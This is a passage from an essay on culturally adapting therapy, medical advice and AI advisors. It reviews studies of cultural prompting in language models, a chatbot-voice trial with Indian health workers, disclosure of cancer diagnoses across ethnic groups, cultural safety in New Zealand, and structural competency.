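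The measured benefit again depended on the comparison. In the 16 studies that counted recoveries, the odds of recovering were 9.8 times higher with adapted treatment than with no treatment, but only about 3.4 times higher than with other active treatments.

Other reviewers are less convinced that adaptation helps. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring* (2025), an article on therapy with Asian American families, notes that only a handful of studies have found adapted CBT more effective than standard CBT, and that many studies had no point of comparison. Earlier meta-analyses found benefits ranging from almost none to large. Hall and colleagues also found no evidence that unadapted treatments fail with ethnic minorities. An adaptation can do harm if it removes the part of a treatment that worked. These findings give a therapist who has a good standard treatment but no adapted one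 a reason to use the standard treatment and watch how the patient responds.

Hall and colleagues argue that including minority patients in trials of standard treatments isn't enough unless someone checks each group's results. They are responding to the view that adaptation is unnecessary because these trials already include such patients. They cite an obesity prevention program that reduced body mass in its participants as a whole but, on closer analysis, had worked only for the Latina participants and not for the European American or African American ones.

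It is less clear whether deep changes add much to surface ones. *Promising Directions* (2024) reviewed psychological and behavioral programs for people with advanced cancer. Programs with both kinds of change improved quality of life more than programs with only surface changes, but did no better on other outcomes. On the other hand, *Cultural adaptations of third-wave psychotherapies in Gulf Cooperation Council countries* (2024) cites a meta-analysis of eight studies of treatments that patients follow with minimal guidance, in which the benefits for depression and anxiety grew with the number of items on the 1995 list that developers had adapted. But developers who adapt more items may also be more careful in general, which could explain the larger benefits, and eight studies are too few to rule that out.

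### Why adapting to a group can miss the person

An adaptation can help a group on average and still be wrong for many of its members. Clinical research has often found that depressed patients in East and South Asia report more bodily symptoms, such as fatigue and pain, while Western patients report more psychological ones, such as feeling worthless. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians. A doctor who didn't know about this difference could miss many cases of depression, but one who expected bodily complaints from every Malaysian Chinese patient would be wrong for 40% of them. The label that suited Miss Lin would similarly confuse Chinese patients who already accept that they are depressed.

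The trials don't show which members of a group an adaptation suits. Hall and colleagues tried to record how far participants had taken up mainstream American ways, but too few studies reported it. So a therapist can't tell from the team's average whether a treatment adapted for recent immigrants also helps their grandchildren.

Adaptation can do the most damage when a person's trouble comes from the norm the advisor is adapting to. *Tailored Emotional LLM-Supporter* (Liu, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) presents CultureCare, a dataset built from 462 Reddit posts by people in distress, in four cultures labeled Arabic, Chinese, German and Jewish. Strict parenting and the rejection of gay people were among the most common themes in the Arabic posts, and the Chinese posts included verbal abuse and "tiger parents". Liu and colleagues reasonably warn that advice to cut ties with one's family can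 seem offensive or immoral in a culture that values family duty. But a young man whose family has rejected him for being gay may need that advice, and an advisor that had adapted to "Arab family values" would be slow to give it. Posts on anonymous forums probably overrepresent people at odds with their families, and questions to chatbots may too.

### Telling a model which culture to answer for

Cultural prompting is the easiest way to adapt an AI advisor to a person's culture. The developer adds an instruction telling the model which culture to answer for, and the model draws on what it learned about that culture in training.

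Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested this on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Each model answered a 24-question survey on values, much of it about work, 50 times with no cultural instruction and 50 times with an instruction for each of six countries. The researchers turned the answers into scores on six dimensions, such as individualism, and added up the differences from each country's real scores. Without an instruction, five models were closest to the United States. With one, seven moved closer to the requested countries overall, while Llama 3.1 moved 27% further away.

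Telling the models to answer for France moved them further from the real French scores, from an average of 164 points away to 186. They were only 114 points from the American scores, and every model was closer to the United States than to France. The instruction apparently made the models answer like a generic Westerner. Even a perfect match would have limited value for an advisor, because these scores are national averages and individual users differ from the average.

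Sakai and colleagues told five models that a person with depression was American, Canadian, Australian, Japanese, Chinese or Indian, and had them pick one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14. With English prompts, only 3 of 30 settings matched the clinical pattern of more bodily symptoms in the East. The models mostly picked the same symptoms, such as fatigue or depressed mood, whatever the nationality. Prompts in Chinese, Japanese or Hindi brought the answers closer to the clinical pattern in half the settings, but the overall change was not significant.

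A model that ignores the pattern could miss depression in someone like Miss Lin, who came in with palpitations, while one that reproduces it too faithfully would predict palpitations in every Chinese student. The pattern is also less consistent than the test assumes. Sakai and colleagues cite one clinical study that found depressed mood more common among Australian patients than Chinese ones, and another that found it more common among Chinese patients than Canadian ones.

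People sometimes prefer an AI's replies when it has been told to consider the user's culture. In *Cultural Prompting Improves the Empathy and Cultural Responsiveness of GPT-Generated Therapy Responses* (Xie, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), 36 Chinese Americans rated AI replies to messages from family caregivers. An instruction to consider the caregivers' Chinese background raised GPT-4o's average rating for cultural competence from 4.01 to 5.00 out of 7, and for empathy from 3.52 to 3.94 out of 5. DeepSeek-V3's ratings barely changed, even though its training data is mostly English and Chinese. Nineteen of the 36 raters preferred the prompted GPT-4o to the three other versions.

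In one example, a caregiver faces a hard decision about her mother. The ordinary reply says it is normal to feel uncertain and asks about her biggest concern. The prompted reply praises her "sense of duty and filial piety" and tells her that whatever she decides reflects her care for her mother. Many people would find the prompted reply comforting, but a daughter who resents the duty would find it much less so, and neither reply helps her decide.

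The choice of messages also favored cultural prompting, because community partners wrote 144 and the researchers kept only the 45 with rich cultural content. They discarded "Every time I see the hospital bills, I'm getting a headache" as not culturally salient. A caregiver with that problem needs help with money, much as the bus driver needed different clinic hours, and an advisor told to think about Chinese culture could easily overlook that need.

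With CultureCare, Liu and colleagues compared cultural prompting with more detailed guidance. They had three small models (seven or eight billion parameters each) reply to the Reddit posts. In one condition, the model played someone from the poster's culture. In a second, it followed guidelines from a standard inventory of cross-cultural counseling skills. In a third, it received notes by a person from that culture, marking where the post expressed distress or referred to culture. A fourth condition combined all three.

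Another model graded the replies for cultural awareness on a five-point scale. For Aya Expanse, the best of the three models, role-play raised the average only from 3.37 to 3.51, while the combination raised it to 4.16. The other two models gained less from the combination, and nothing on the German posts. Human raters from each culture also picked the best method for each model. In all 12 pairings of model and culture, the method they picked for cultural awareness included the notes.

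Each note was about one person's post, so the models did best when someone pointed out what that user had said. This is closer to listening than to applying facts about a country. A deployed advisor has no annotator and would have to pick out those details itself.

Even so, a reply can score well on cultural awareness and still be of little use. In the paper's opening example, a 17-year-old from Sudan writes that stigma rules out therapy and that boxing might help with his anger. The adapted reply tells him that men in Arab cultures "are expected to be stoic" and suggests talking to a trusted relative or friend. He is a better source on what is expected of Sudanese men than the model is. The human reply on Reddit told him to try boxing and asked whether he could find a discreet therapist.

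Two psychologists also reviewed 200 replies. They agreed that 80% of the models' replies did not add to the poster's distress, compared with 28% of the Reddit replies. The models did better than Reddit, but not adding to someone's distress is a low standard for an advisor.

### What users like and what helps them

None of these AI studies measured whether anyone was better off. A trial in India came closer, because some of the advice was wrong and the researchers could see who would follow it. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain worked with 61 community health workers, known as ASHAs, in rural Rajasthan (*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, 2025). These women support mothers and newborns in their own communities, often with little training or supervision.

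Each woman saw mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same health advice in different voices. One was neutral. Another reported what most local ASHAs do ("84% ASHAs in your block give BCG at birth"). A third told the story of a named colleague, and the last cited health department guidelines. The women compared the chatbots in pairs and chose the one they preferred. They then read four answers, some correct and some wrong, and said whether they would follow each one. The table combines routine questions with harder ones, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth. Its counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

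| Voice of the chatbot | Comparisons won | Would follow correct advice | Would follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's story | 53 of 61 | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 |
| What most local ASHAs do | 36 of 61 | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| Neutral | 22 of 61 | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 |
| Health department | 11 of 61 | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 |

The women liked the colleague's voice best by far and would have followed nearly all of its wrong advice. The chatbot wrongly told one of them that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this, but she agreed because the chatbot said another ASHA from her health center had given the same advice. The women liked the official voice least, but when the chatbot used it, they rejected almost all the wrong advice and accepted most of the correct advice. Some said its formal tone made them slow down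 and compare the answer with what they knew.

Tone may be only part of the explanation, because the four chatbots also offered different evidence for the same advice. An ASHA who knows the department's guidelines from her training can recognize a false statement about them, but she can't check a claim that a colleague stopped counseling a family. That claim might well be true even though the colleague was wrong to stop. The women were answering a researcher, with no patient in front of them, and the numbers are small, but the gap between 34 of 36 and 2 of 25 is too wide to attribute to chance.

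A change of messenger is usually a surface adaptation, but here it mattered more than whether the advice was right. Preferences still matter, because a patient who dislikes her treatment may leave it, as Miss Lin did. Several ASHAs said they could ask the friendly chatbot about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged, and a worker who never asks gets no advice. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest changing the voice to fit the situation. But an AI advisor can't identify which of its answers are wrong, so it can't reserve the official voice for them. It could keep a friendly tone throughout and cite a real guideline that the user can check whenever a mistake could hurt someone. It should not present an invented colleague, like Radhika in the mock-ups. The researchers told the women afterward that the colleagues were fictional, but users of a chatbot in daily use would get no such explanation.

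### Bitter leaf for malaria

Adapting the content of medical advice is riskier than adapting its voice. *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) opens with two chatbot answers to a question about treating malaria in Nigeria. The adapted answer mentions bitter leaf, a widely used herbal remedy. The other doesn't, and the caption describes that answer as "medically accurate" but lacking local context. Malaria can kill within days, so a patient who drinks bitter leaf tea and waits to see if it works could die of a disease that drugs would have cured.

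The researchers collected more than 130 pairs, each matching a herbal remedy with one of ten African countries. They kept only remedies with published results comparable to those of a standard drug, though they acknowledge that the two may not always be equivalent. They then gave five medical models questions with four possible answers: the right herb, a wrong herb, the right Western medicine and a wrong one. Only the right herb counted as correct, so a model got no credit for choosing the right Western medicine.

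When a model saw only the four answers, with no patient or illness, it chose the right herb 25% to 39% of the time. With a full description of the patient, it did so 48% to 52% of the time. This gain is weak evidence of successful adaptation, because the full version also named the illness and asked for a "traditional medicinal herbal plant". The models chose the wrong herb 37% to 49% of the time. The question steered them toward herbs, but when they chose one, it was the right one only 50% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding irrelevant cultural notes to the answers raised one model's score by another 10 points, which suggests that it was responding to the cultural wording more than to the medicine.

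This weakness would make an advisor dangerous, and users would find it hard to notice, because advice naming the wrong herb from the right country sounds as informed as advice naming the right one. The study did not measure harm to patients. It also tested fairly small models, and newer ones may be more accurate about plants. But even an advisor that identified every herb correctly would need to explain whether to take the herb instead of the drug or alongside it, which the multiple-choice questions could not test.

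Advice that leaves out herbs is also unsafe. Nimo and colleagues report that roughly 80% of Africans rely on traditional herbal medicine for primary care, so many people who ask about a fever will already have taken a herbal remedy. An advisor could tell a user in Nigeria with a fever to get a malaria test today and to take the full course of drugs if it is positive. It could then ask whether she is using bitter leaf or any other remedy, check for interactions, and tell her not to delay the test or the drugs while waiting for the remedy to work.

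## When a cultural preference conflicts with a professional standard

When a user drinks bitter leaf tea and an advisor wants her to take a malaria test, both want her to get well and disagree only about how. The conflict is harder when a person or family wants something that a profession considers wrong. In medicine, the most familiar example is whether to tell patients that they are dying.

### Telling patients the truth

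American doctors have not always thought they should tell patients about a serious illness. *Truth Telling in Culturally Diverse World* (Jotkowitz, Glick and Guzendheit, 2023) quotes the American Medical Association's 1940 code, under which a physician was to warn "the friends of the patient" of dangerous developments, but not the patient. In a 1961 survey, 90% of American physicians did not tell patients that they had cancer. When researchers repeated the survey in 1979, 97% had a policy of telling them.

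By the 1990s, some bioethicists suspected that the new rule suited only some patients. In *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior citizen centers in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked what a doctor should do when a patient has incurable cancer that has spread. The table shows how many favored each course.

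| The doctor should... | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tell the patient the diagnosis | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| tell the patient that he or she will probably die | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| let the patient decide about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

At least 90% of every group thought the doctor should tell the family, so the groups disagreed mainly about whether to tell the patient too. Most Korean Americans (57%) wanted the family to decide about life support.

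These differences are large, but they are a poor guide to what any one patient wants. A doctor who hid the diagnosis from every Korean American patient would be going against the views of 47% of the group. She also couldn't assume that every European American patient would want to hear that he would probably die, since 31% of that group did not favor telling a patient this.

Views also differed within each group. Among Mexican Americans, 83% of those who used more English and spent more time with "Anglos" favored telling the patient the diagnosis, compared with 60% of the rest. Among Korean Americans, 52% of those under 81 favored telling the patient, compared with 25% of those 81 or older. Among European Americans, 52% of Jewish respondents favored revealing a fatal prognosis, compared with 75% of the others.

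The questions were about "the patient" rather than the respondent. Someone may think doctors should generally spare patients bad news and still want to know about her own tumor. For instance, many Chinese families object to telling the patient, but most people in a Hong Kong population survey wanted to be told.

The figures are also old, and customs change. Blackhall and colleagues cited evidence that doctors in Japan rarely told patients they had cancer. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* summarizes a later survey in which only 16.3% of Japanese oncologists deferred to the family on disclosure, compared with 6.9% of American ones. That survey concerned children with cancer, so the two findings aren't strictly comparable, but an AI advisor that has learned that Japanese doctors rarely tell patients they have cancer may well be out of date.

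Families who object to giving a patient bad news usually fear that it will do harm. Searight and Gafford (2005), in *Cultural Diversity at the End of Life*, add that in some places telling the patient can seem disrespectful or impolite. A more radical objection is that speaking of a bad outcome can help cause it. Joseph Carrese and Lorna Rhodes heard this view when they interviewed 34 Navajo men and women, eight of them health workers, for a study that Health Progress summarized in *Trends and Ideas* (1995). Their informants held that thought and language shape reality, and that a doctor who lists an operation's risks therefore endangers the patient.

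Carrese and Rhodes asked 22 Navajo informants about advance directives, documents in which people state what treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Three found the idea somewhat acceptable, and ten refused to discuss it because they considered it too dangerous. Yet federal law requires hospitals to raise the subject. Carrese and Rhodes described the informants' view as traditional but widely held, and noted that some Navajos may be comfortable with frank talk about risks and even expect it.

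### Offering the truth

In 1993 the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed a compromise he called "offering truth". Instead of announcing the diagnosis or hiding it, the doctor asks the patient how much he wants to know and whether he would rather she talked to someone else. The patient has a right to the truth but doesn't have to hear it. Blackhall and colleagues cite Freedman in advising doctors to ask patients whether they want to be informed and involved or would prefer their families to handle such matters, and to respect either answer.

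An ethics column in I.M. Matters (2008), a publication for internists, discusses a woman whose sons insist that her doctor not tell her about her cancer. Ideally, the doctor would have asked her at the start how she wanted to handle information and decisions. If she wants to know, the doctor must tell her. If she prefers to leave it to her sons, the doctor has some justification for doing as they ask. She will also need her sons' support, and she could lose it if the doctor alienates them. Even if the doctor ends up not telling her, it matters whether she wanted that or only her sons did.

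Some families object even to asking patients how much they want to know, because a patient who hears that question just after a biopsy can guess that the news is bad. But the question reveals this only if the doctor reserves it for patients with bad news. Suppose one biopsy in five finds cancer. If the doctor asks only the patients who have it, anyone who knows the doctor's habits will learn the diagnosis from the question. If the doctor asks everyone before the biopsy, a patient who hears the question still has a one-in-five chance of cancer.

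If it's too late for that, she can ask a question that doesn't mention illness, such as whom the patient would like her to talk to about the results. This might suit some of the Navajo informants too, though perhaps not the ten who wouldn't discuss advance directives at all. For someone who believes that talking about a bad outcome helps bring it about, even a question about one does some of the harm.

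If relatives forbid the doctor to ask the patient anything, the doctor should usually ask anyway. The relatives are assuming they know what the patient wants, and they may not. The patient may also have guessed the truth already. *In the Literature* (1999), written by a doctor from Italy who came to practice under American rules, describes Italian patients who suspected the truth while their families and doctors hid it. Such patients can't talk about the illness with the people closest to them.

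Saint Joseph's University's *Truth-Telling in Medicine* makes an exception when doctors have compelling evidence that the truth would cause real and predictable harm, as when the news would make a depressed patient actively suicidal. Many relatives fear such harm. One relative quoted in *Refugee Family Health Brokers' (FHBs') Experiences with Health Care Providers* said that their mother "almost died from just hearing the news" that she had cancer. A doctor should take such a history seriously because it is evidence about this patient, unlike a general claim that people from her country can't bear this kind of news.

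The American Medical Association's code now comes close to Freedman's position. Except in emergencies, doctors may not withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent. They should ask patients, preferably in advance, how they want to receive information, and honor a genuine request to hear less or to have the doctor tell someone else. *Controversies in Oncologist-Patient Communication* similarly describes autonomy as getting as much information as the patient wants, so that he can take part in decisions as much as he wants to.

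### A couple who want traditional roles

Counselors often face conflicts about how people should live, where they may have no fact to offer that the client doesn't already know. Suppose a therapist committed to equality between men and women sees a couple who keep fighting about money. Both want the husband to earn the income and have the final say on large purchases, and the wife to run the home. They want help living this way without the fights, but the therapist suspects that the arrangement causes the fights.

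Under the American Counseling Association's 2014 code, counselors must avoid imposing their own values on clients and may not refer clients elsewhere solely because of a conflict with those values. The therapist shouldn't try to win the couple over to her values or refer them elsewhere just because theirs differ. She can still ask whether the arrangement is causing the fights, as she would ask a couple who split every bill and resented it.

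Feminist therapists have long objected that neutrality of this kind favors whichever partner already has more power. A wife raised never to contradict her husband may say in front of him that she is content even if she is not. Therapists therefore have good reason to be cautious, but if they dismiss every such statement as the product of upbringing, clients have no way to disagree with them about marriage.

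The therapist needs evidence that doesn't depend on whether she likes the arrangement. She could see each partner alone and ask the wife when she last refused her husband something and what happened, whether she can get money without his permission, and whether she is afraid of him. A wife who talked her husband out of buying a truck last spring is in a different position from one who can't remember ever saying no, even if both call their marriages traditional.

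It would probably also help if the therapist briefly said that her own views on marriage differ from the couple's. They could then take her views into account when she asks about their arrangement, instead of having to guess at them.

### Where deference stops

If the wife is afraid of her husband, her safety comes before the couple's preferences about roles. All American states require certain professionals, including doctors, to report suspected child abuse, though many make some allowance for parents who treat a sick child through prayer. Since the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff* decision in 1976, therapists there have had to take reasonable steps to protect anyone a client seriously threatens, and many other states have similar rules. In England and Wales, health professionals and teachers must tell the police if they learn in their work that a girl under 18 has undergone genital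 cutting.

Adults can accept many risks for themselves, but parents can't consent to serious harm on a child's behalf. So a doctor may let a woman leave decisions about her cancer treatment to her sons, but may not defer to the family in the same way about her daughter's safety. The doctor still has to get the facts right. A clinician who mistakes the marks of coining (rubbing the skin with a coin as a remedy) for bruises from a beating has a duty to report the suspected abuse, and the report can harm the family.

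A surgeon quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Shelf Life* faced this conflict over a girl whose grandmother objected to surgery. To show respect, the surgeon told the grandmother that the decision was hers. But some of the hospital's social workers were seeking a court order to operate against the family's wishes. The surgeon thought the order might save the girl's life but would also "make a liar and an enemy of me". Professionals who may have to override a family should say so at the start, even though it will sound less respectful.

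### Deference, one standard or a fixed procedure

The case for deferring to a person's culture begins with doubts about the professional standard. Sargent and Smith-Morris argue in *Questioning Our Principles* that the individualistic idea of autonomy is a Euro-American value that clinicians can't ethically apply in every setting. If a woman makes all her important decisions with her family, a doctor who insists that she make a medical decision alone is overruling her. Blackhall and colleagues warn that such insistence may be another form of "doctor knows best". American doctors also reversed their practice on telling patients they have cancer within 18 years, which is a reason for some modesty about the current rule.

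It is hard to decide what the culture requires. The Korean Americans in Los Angeles were almost evenly split on disclosure, so a doctor could not have deferred to all of them. She would probably defer to whichever relative spoke for the family, and that relative may not be the one who knows the patient best.

C. H. Patterson preferred one standard of good care for everyone. He thought therapy depends on clients disclosing their thoughts and feelings, whatever their background. On this view, a therapist who excuses a client from talking about himself because his culture discourages it gives him worse therapy out of respect. Stephen Weinrach and Kenneth Thomas criticized the counseling competencies in 2002, partly for emphasizing race at the expense of other differences between clients.

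Fairness is probably the best argument for a single standard. If a doctor tells a white woman that she has cancer but keeps the same news from a Korean American woman because of her ethnicity, the second woman gets less care. She also can't complain, because she doesn't know what the doctor left out.

But someone has to decide what the standard contains. Patterson requires clients to talk about themselves, and this may be one of the Western habits that both Stanley Sue and Derald Wing Sue saw in supposedly universal methods.

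Freedman's offer suggests a third policy, in which the profession sets the procedure and the person chooses within it. This works for patients who want to know and for those who don't. It lets a woman leave the whole matter to her sons, which a rule of telling everyone would not allow, and it stops her sons from taking over without her agreement. The Catholic Health Association's *Care Across Cultures* describes a similar approach. Its curriculum teaches physicians to ask every patient, whatever their culture, about their preferences, and to negotiate a solution that meets the family's concerns without violating the physician's integrity.

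This procedure still treats the individual as the one who chooses, even if she chooses to let someone else decide, so a critic could call it the single standard reduced to a few rules. But it asks very little of a patient who thinks of her illness as a family matter, because she can answer its one question by naming her eldest son. The doctor should ask when her sons are out of the room. If the doctor never asks, a patient who wanted to know may lose her chance to settle her affairs or say goodbye. For most patients, that is much worse than being asked a question they would rather leave to their family, so the fixed procedure is the best default for deciding who hears what.

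### Facts, manner, decisions and aims

Culture should affect some parts of an AI advisor's advice more than others. These parts are the factual claims, the way they are presented, and the assumptions about who will decide and what they want to achieve.

An advisor should give everyone the same facts, because a patient's culture or beliefs don't change whether a drug cures malaria or how far a tumor has spread. If a mother asks whether the evil eye has made her baby sick, the advisor should tell her the likely medical causes and which symptoms need a doctor at once. It needn't mock the belief, but it shouldn't list the evil eye as a cause just to be polite.

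An advisor has much more room to defer to the user on **the manner of telling**. A user who pastes in her own scan report wants to know what it means, but may not want to know how long people with that result usually live. An advisor can explain the finding in plain words and, as in Freedman's offer, ask whether she would like to talk about the outlook. If a user doesn't want to hear about bad outcomes, an advisor could phrase instructions in terms of recovery, such as by telling her that calling the ward about any fever will help her heal. But if taking two of her drugs together could kill her, it has to say so clearly.

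The fixed procedure determines who decides, but an AI advisor often hears from only one family member, so the woman whose father has pancreatic cancer would have to make Freedman's offer to him herself. If she asked for a fake hospital letter saying that he had an ulcer, the advisor should refuse, because nothing suggests that he has agreed to be deceived, and lying to him about his illness is very different from not telling him more than he wants to know.

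The user should set most of the aims. If a couple with traditional roles asks a chatbot how to stop fighting about money, it should help them budget within their arrangement before suggesting that they change it. It could still mention that some couples in their position fight less when both partners can see the accounts. But the chatbot should stop deferring to the user when someone else would suffer serious harm. If a father asks how to arrange genital cutting for his daughter, the chatbot should refuse to help and clearly explain the damage it does and the law. Because the chatbot can't examine the girl or visit the home, it should also say who can help protect her.

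### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

Two leading AI companies have published documents on how their models should handle such conflicts. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models should generally answer moral questions by giving relevant context, including laws, social norms and varying cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. But they should state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong. On international or multicultural questions, they should describe each significant view, while on domestic topics they should generally start from perspectives well established in the region.

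OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists two later updates to the Model Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026. The announced changes include guidance on teenagers, false premises and being clear about what a model can do, but nothing on culture. Many of the Spec's rules are defaults, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes from hard rules that users can't override. So a Catholic who wants advice from within the Church's teaching can ask for it instead of a survey of opinions.

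Starting from regional perspectives makes sense for a question about wedding gifts or inheritance law. It is riskier for personal moral advice, because the region's established view may be what the user is struggling with. Models may also get that view wrong, as they often did with everyday norms in the test by Eriksson and colleagues.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more on the model's judgment. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. On contested political and moral questions, it should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself, but speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Anthropic also wants Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that people with very different values could accept, and to be wary of reducing the world's diversity.

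Anthropic's rules on honesty fit the disclosure problem well. Claude should not tell even white lies, but it can choose what to emphasize and how to put it kindly. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person with a difficult diagnosis may want to talk without hearing the odds that a treatment will work, so Claude may need to find out gently what the person wants to know, which resembles Freedman's approach. Under these rules, Claude could leave a prognosis unmentioned if a patient wanted that, but it could not tell him that he was going to recover, even if his family firmly believed that kindness required it.

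Both companies come close to combining one standard for facts with individual choice about most other things, but their models may not behave this way. In Luther and Brown's survey, most models answered like Americans by default. The survey didn't test advice, but a model with that default could easily present an American view of family life as neutral.

### Users who disagree with their own culture

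Suppose an eldest daughter tells an AI advisor that her family expects her to give up her job to look after her father. She doesn't want to, and asks whether she is being selfish. An advisor that deferred to her culture would side with her family, even though she belongs to that culture as much as they do. Telling her she owes her parents nothing would be equally presumptuous, since she may love her father and partly agree with her family.

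The norm is still relevant because it helps predict what other people will do. If refusing usually leads relatives to cut off contact, she needs to take that into account. The advisor can ask what has happened to others in her family who refused, whether she depends on them for money or housing, and whether anyone might hurt her. It can also help her look for an arrangement her family might accept, such as paying for a caregiver or sharing the work with her brothers. She still decides how much weight the duty itself deserves.

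The advisor can tell her that wanting to keep a job is not in itself selfish, and that people in her culture disagree about how much a daughter owes. It should be careful about describing her relatives' motives, because it has heard only her side and users tend to give better ratings to answers that agree with them. The prompts in *Whose Norms?* simplify her problem by setting a country's expectation against a person's own preference. A real user may hold both and not know which she would give up.

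A teenager may be in more danger. OpenAI's principles for users under 18 encourage involving "parents, guardians and other trusted adults or professionals" when credible risks arise. That is good advice for most teenagers, but a gay 16-year-old who expects his father to beat him or throw him out needs someone else on that list. An advisor should find out whether it is safe for him to talk to his parents before suggesting it. It should also not urge him to come out or leave home when he has nowhere to go.

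People can also dissent from a liberal culture. A woman from a secular Swedish family might convert to a strict religion and ask how to be a more obedient wife. An advisor with liberal defaults may treat her as someone to rescue, though it would respond more calmly to the same request from a woman who grew up in that religion. It should ask both women the questions that the therapist asked the wife in private, about money, fear and what happens when she says no. If the convert's answers are reassuring, the advisor should give her the help she asked for.

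## Self-criticism, power and accountability

A clinician can learn about a patient by asking good questions without examining herself or her employer. She could learn about the bus driver's night shifts without her clinic changing its hours. Cultural humility was also supposed to make practitioners criticize themselves and give up some of their power, and neither is easy to do in an interview.

### What the 1998 paper asked of institutions

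Tervalon and Murray-García wanted hospitals and medical schools to ask themselves whether their faculty included people from diverse backgrounds and whether senior doctors had to take the same multicultural training as the youngest students. They also wanted each institution to examine how it had treated the community around it and what relationship with that community its trainees saw now.

They also asked which of an institution's practices contradict what it teaches. In their example, a school teaches students not to use a patient's children as interpreters. If the hospital doesn't provide an interpreter, a student on the night shift will probably use the child anyway, however carefully she has reflected on her biases.

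The paper suggested that institutions publish goals with deadlines, such as for recruiting faculty or changing the curriculum, so that the community could hold them to those goals. This is the least vague part of the proposal, because outsiders can check whether a hospital has hired the interpreters it promised more easily than whether a surgeon has become humbler. If the hospital breaks its promise, though, they can do little except complain publicly, since the proposal gives them no power over it.

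Partnership with communities was meant to change who counts as an expert. Trainees would work alongside local organizations and learn that people outside the medical center, and even outside Western medicine, know things about health that doctors don't.

### Cultural safety

Cultural safety, an approach from New Zealand nursing, goes further by letting patients judge the care they receive. Irihapeti Ramsden, a Māori nurse and educator, developed it with other Māori nurses, and in 1992 the Nursing Council of New Zealand made it a requirement in nursing and midwifery education. Ramsden described a progression that begins with cultural awareness, when a nurse notices that people differ. The next step is cultural sensitivity, when she accepts those differences as legitimate and starts to examine how her own background affects other people. The last step is cultural safety, and her patients judge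 whether she has reached it, because only they can say whether they feel safe in her care.

On this view, learning customs doesn't make a nurse culturally safe. In *Why cultural safety rather than cultural competency is required*, Curtis, Jones and colleagues (2019) reviewed 59 articles on the two ideas, originally to advise the Medical Council of New Zealand. One definition they collected came with a warning that a nurse's knowledge of customs can do harm. A Māori patient whose family has lost its language and customs may feel worse when he finds that a white nurse knows them better than he does.

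In 2010–2012, Māori life expectancy was 7.3 years shorter than that of other New Zealanders, and Māori patients received fewer tests and medicines than they needed. Curtis and colleagues blamed these gaps mainly on unequal power, bias and social conditions rather than doctors' ignorance of Māori culture. They therefore define cultural safety as requiring practitioners and organizations to examine how their own culture affects care. Patients and their communities decide what is safe, and success is measured by progress toward equal health. But the paper reviewed definitions, so it can't show that adopting this one narrows the gaps.

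Both ways of judging care are needed, because people can like an advisor and still get bad advice from it, as the health workers in Rajasthan did. Patients and communities may also disagree with each other. An Australian definition, quoted in *Identifying the key characteristics of a culturally safe mental health service*, leaves the judgment to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander "individuals, families and communities". This leaves unclear whose view counts if a young woman feels safe with a counselor whom her family distrusts.

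Six years later, Curtis, Loring and colleagues (2025) reported in *Refining the definitions of cultural safety, cultural competency and Indigenous health* that regulators and medical colleges in New Zealand and Australia had adopted their definition, but often superficially. Most training described as cultural safety still taught something closer to cultural competence, and most organizations treated cultural safety as a duty of individual staff, not of the organization itself. Curtis and colleagues also concluded that practitioners can't establish through self-reflection that their practice is culturally safe. They need to hear from patients and colleagues, and to compare their results for patients of different ethnicities.

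They warned that cultural safety was politically vulnerable, and events soon confirmed this. In May 2026, New Zealand's health minister, Simeon Brown, introduced a bill to give ministers more control over the bodies that regulate health professions. In *Bleak Times for Nursing*, Adams, Jull and Carryer (2026) object that the consultation document behind the bill diminished the value of cultural safety. According to that document, more government direction would ensure that regulation "works for patients and the health sector, rather than against them".

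The minister had already been replacing members of the Nursing Council. The nurses' union, NZNO, said in *Attack on Nursing Council’s cultural safety work condemned* (2026) that he had replaced eight since late 2025, four of whom wanted to stay, and that only one Māori member was left. The union is a party to the dispute, but a standard enforced by a government-appointed council depends on who appoints the council.

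New Zealand requires cultural safety in nursing education, but not all of its services are culturally safe. In September 2026 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates claims that the government has breached its treaty with Māori, reported that disabled Māori received culturally unsafe services. In Kaitiaki Nursing New Zealand's *Government urged to partner with Māori after damning Waitangi Tribunal report* (2026), the union leader Kerri Nuku said that occasional training "does not necessarily translate into culturally safe practice".

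### Housing, transport and the price of pills

A conversation with a doctor, however respectful, cannot change some causes of illness. In *Structural competency*, Metzl and Hansen (2014) proposed training doctors to recognize how decisions about, for example, zoning, food supply and insurance show up in the clinic as symptoms or "non-compliance".

Metzl and Hansen's main example is the kind of case trainers use to teach cultural competence. Mrs. Jones, an African American woman in her mid-sixties, comes late to her appointment and won't take her blood pressure medication as prescribed. A conventional class would discuss her background and her attitudes to medicine. Metzl and Hansen would also have students find out where the nearest bus stop is, whether she has been prescribed a brand-name or generic drug, and who decided how many minutes the doctor could spend with her.

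The training has five parts. Students learn to:

- see how forces such as insurance rules and drug prices shape a consultation
- describe those forces with the help of fields such as sociology and urban planning
- reconsider problems that look cultural in those terms
- study attempts to change the conditions and propose their own
- recognize the limits of what they know, which Metzl and Hansen call "structural humility"

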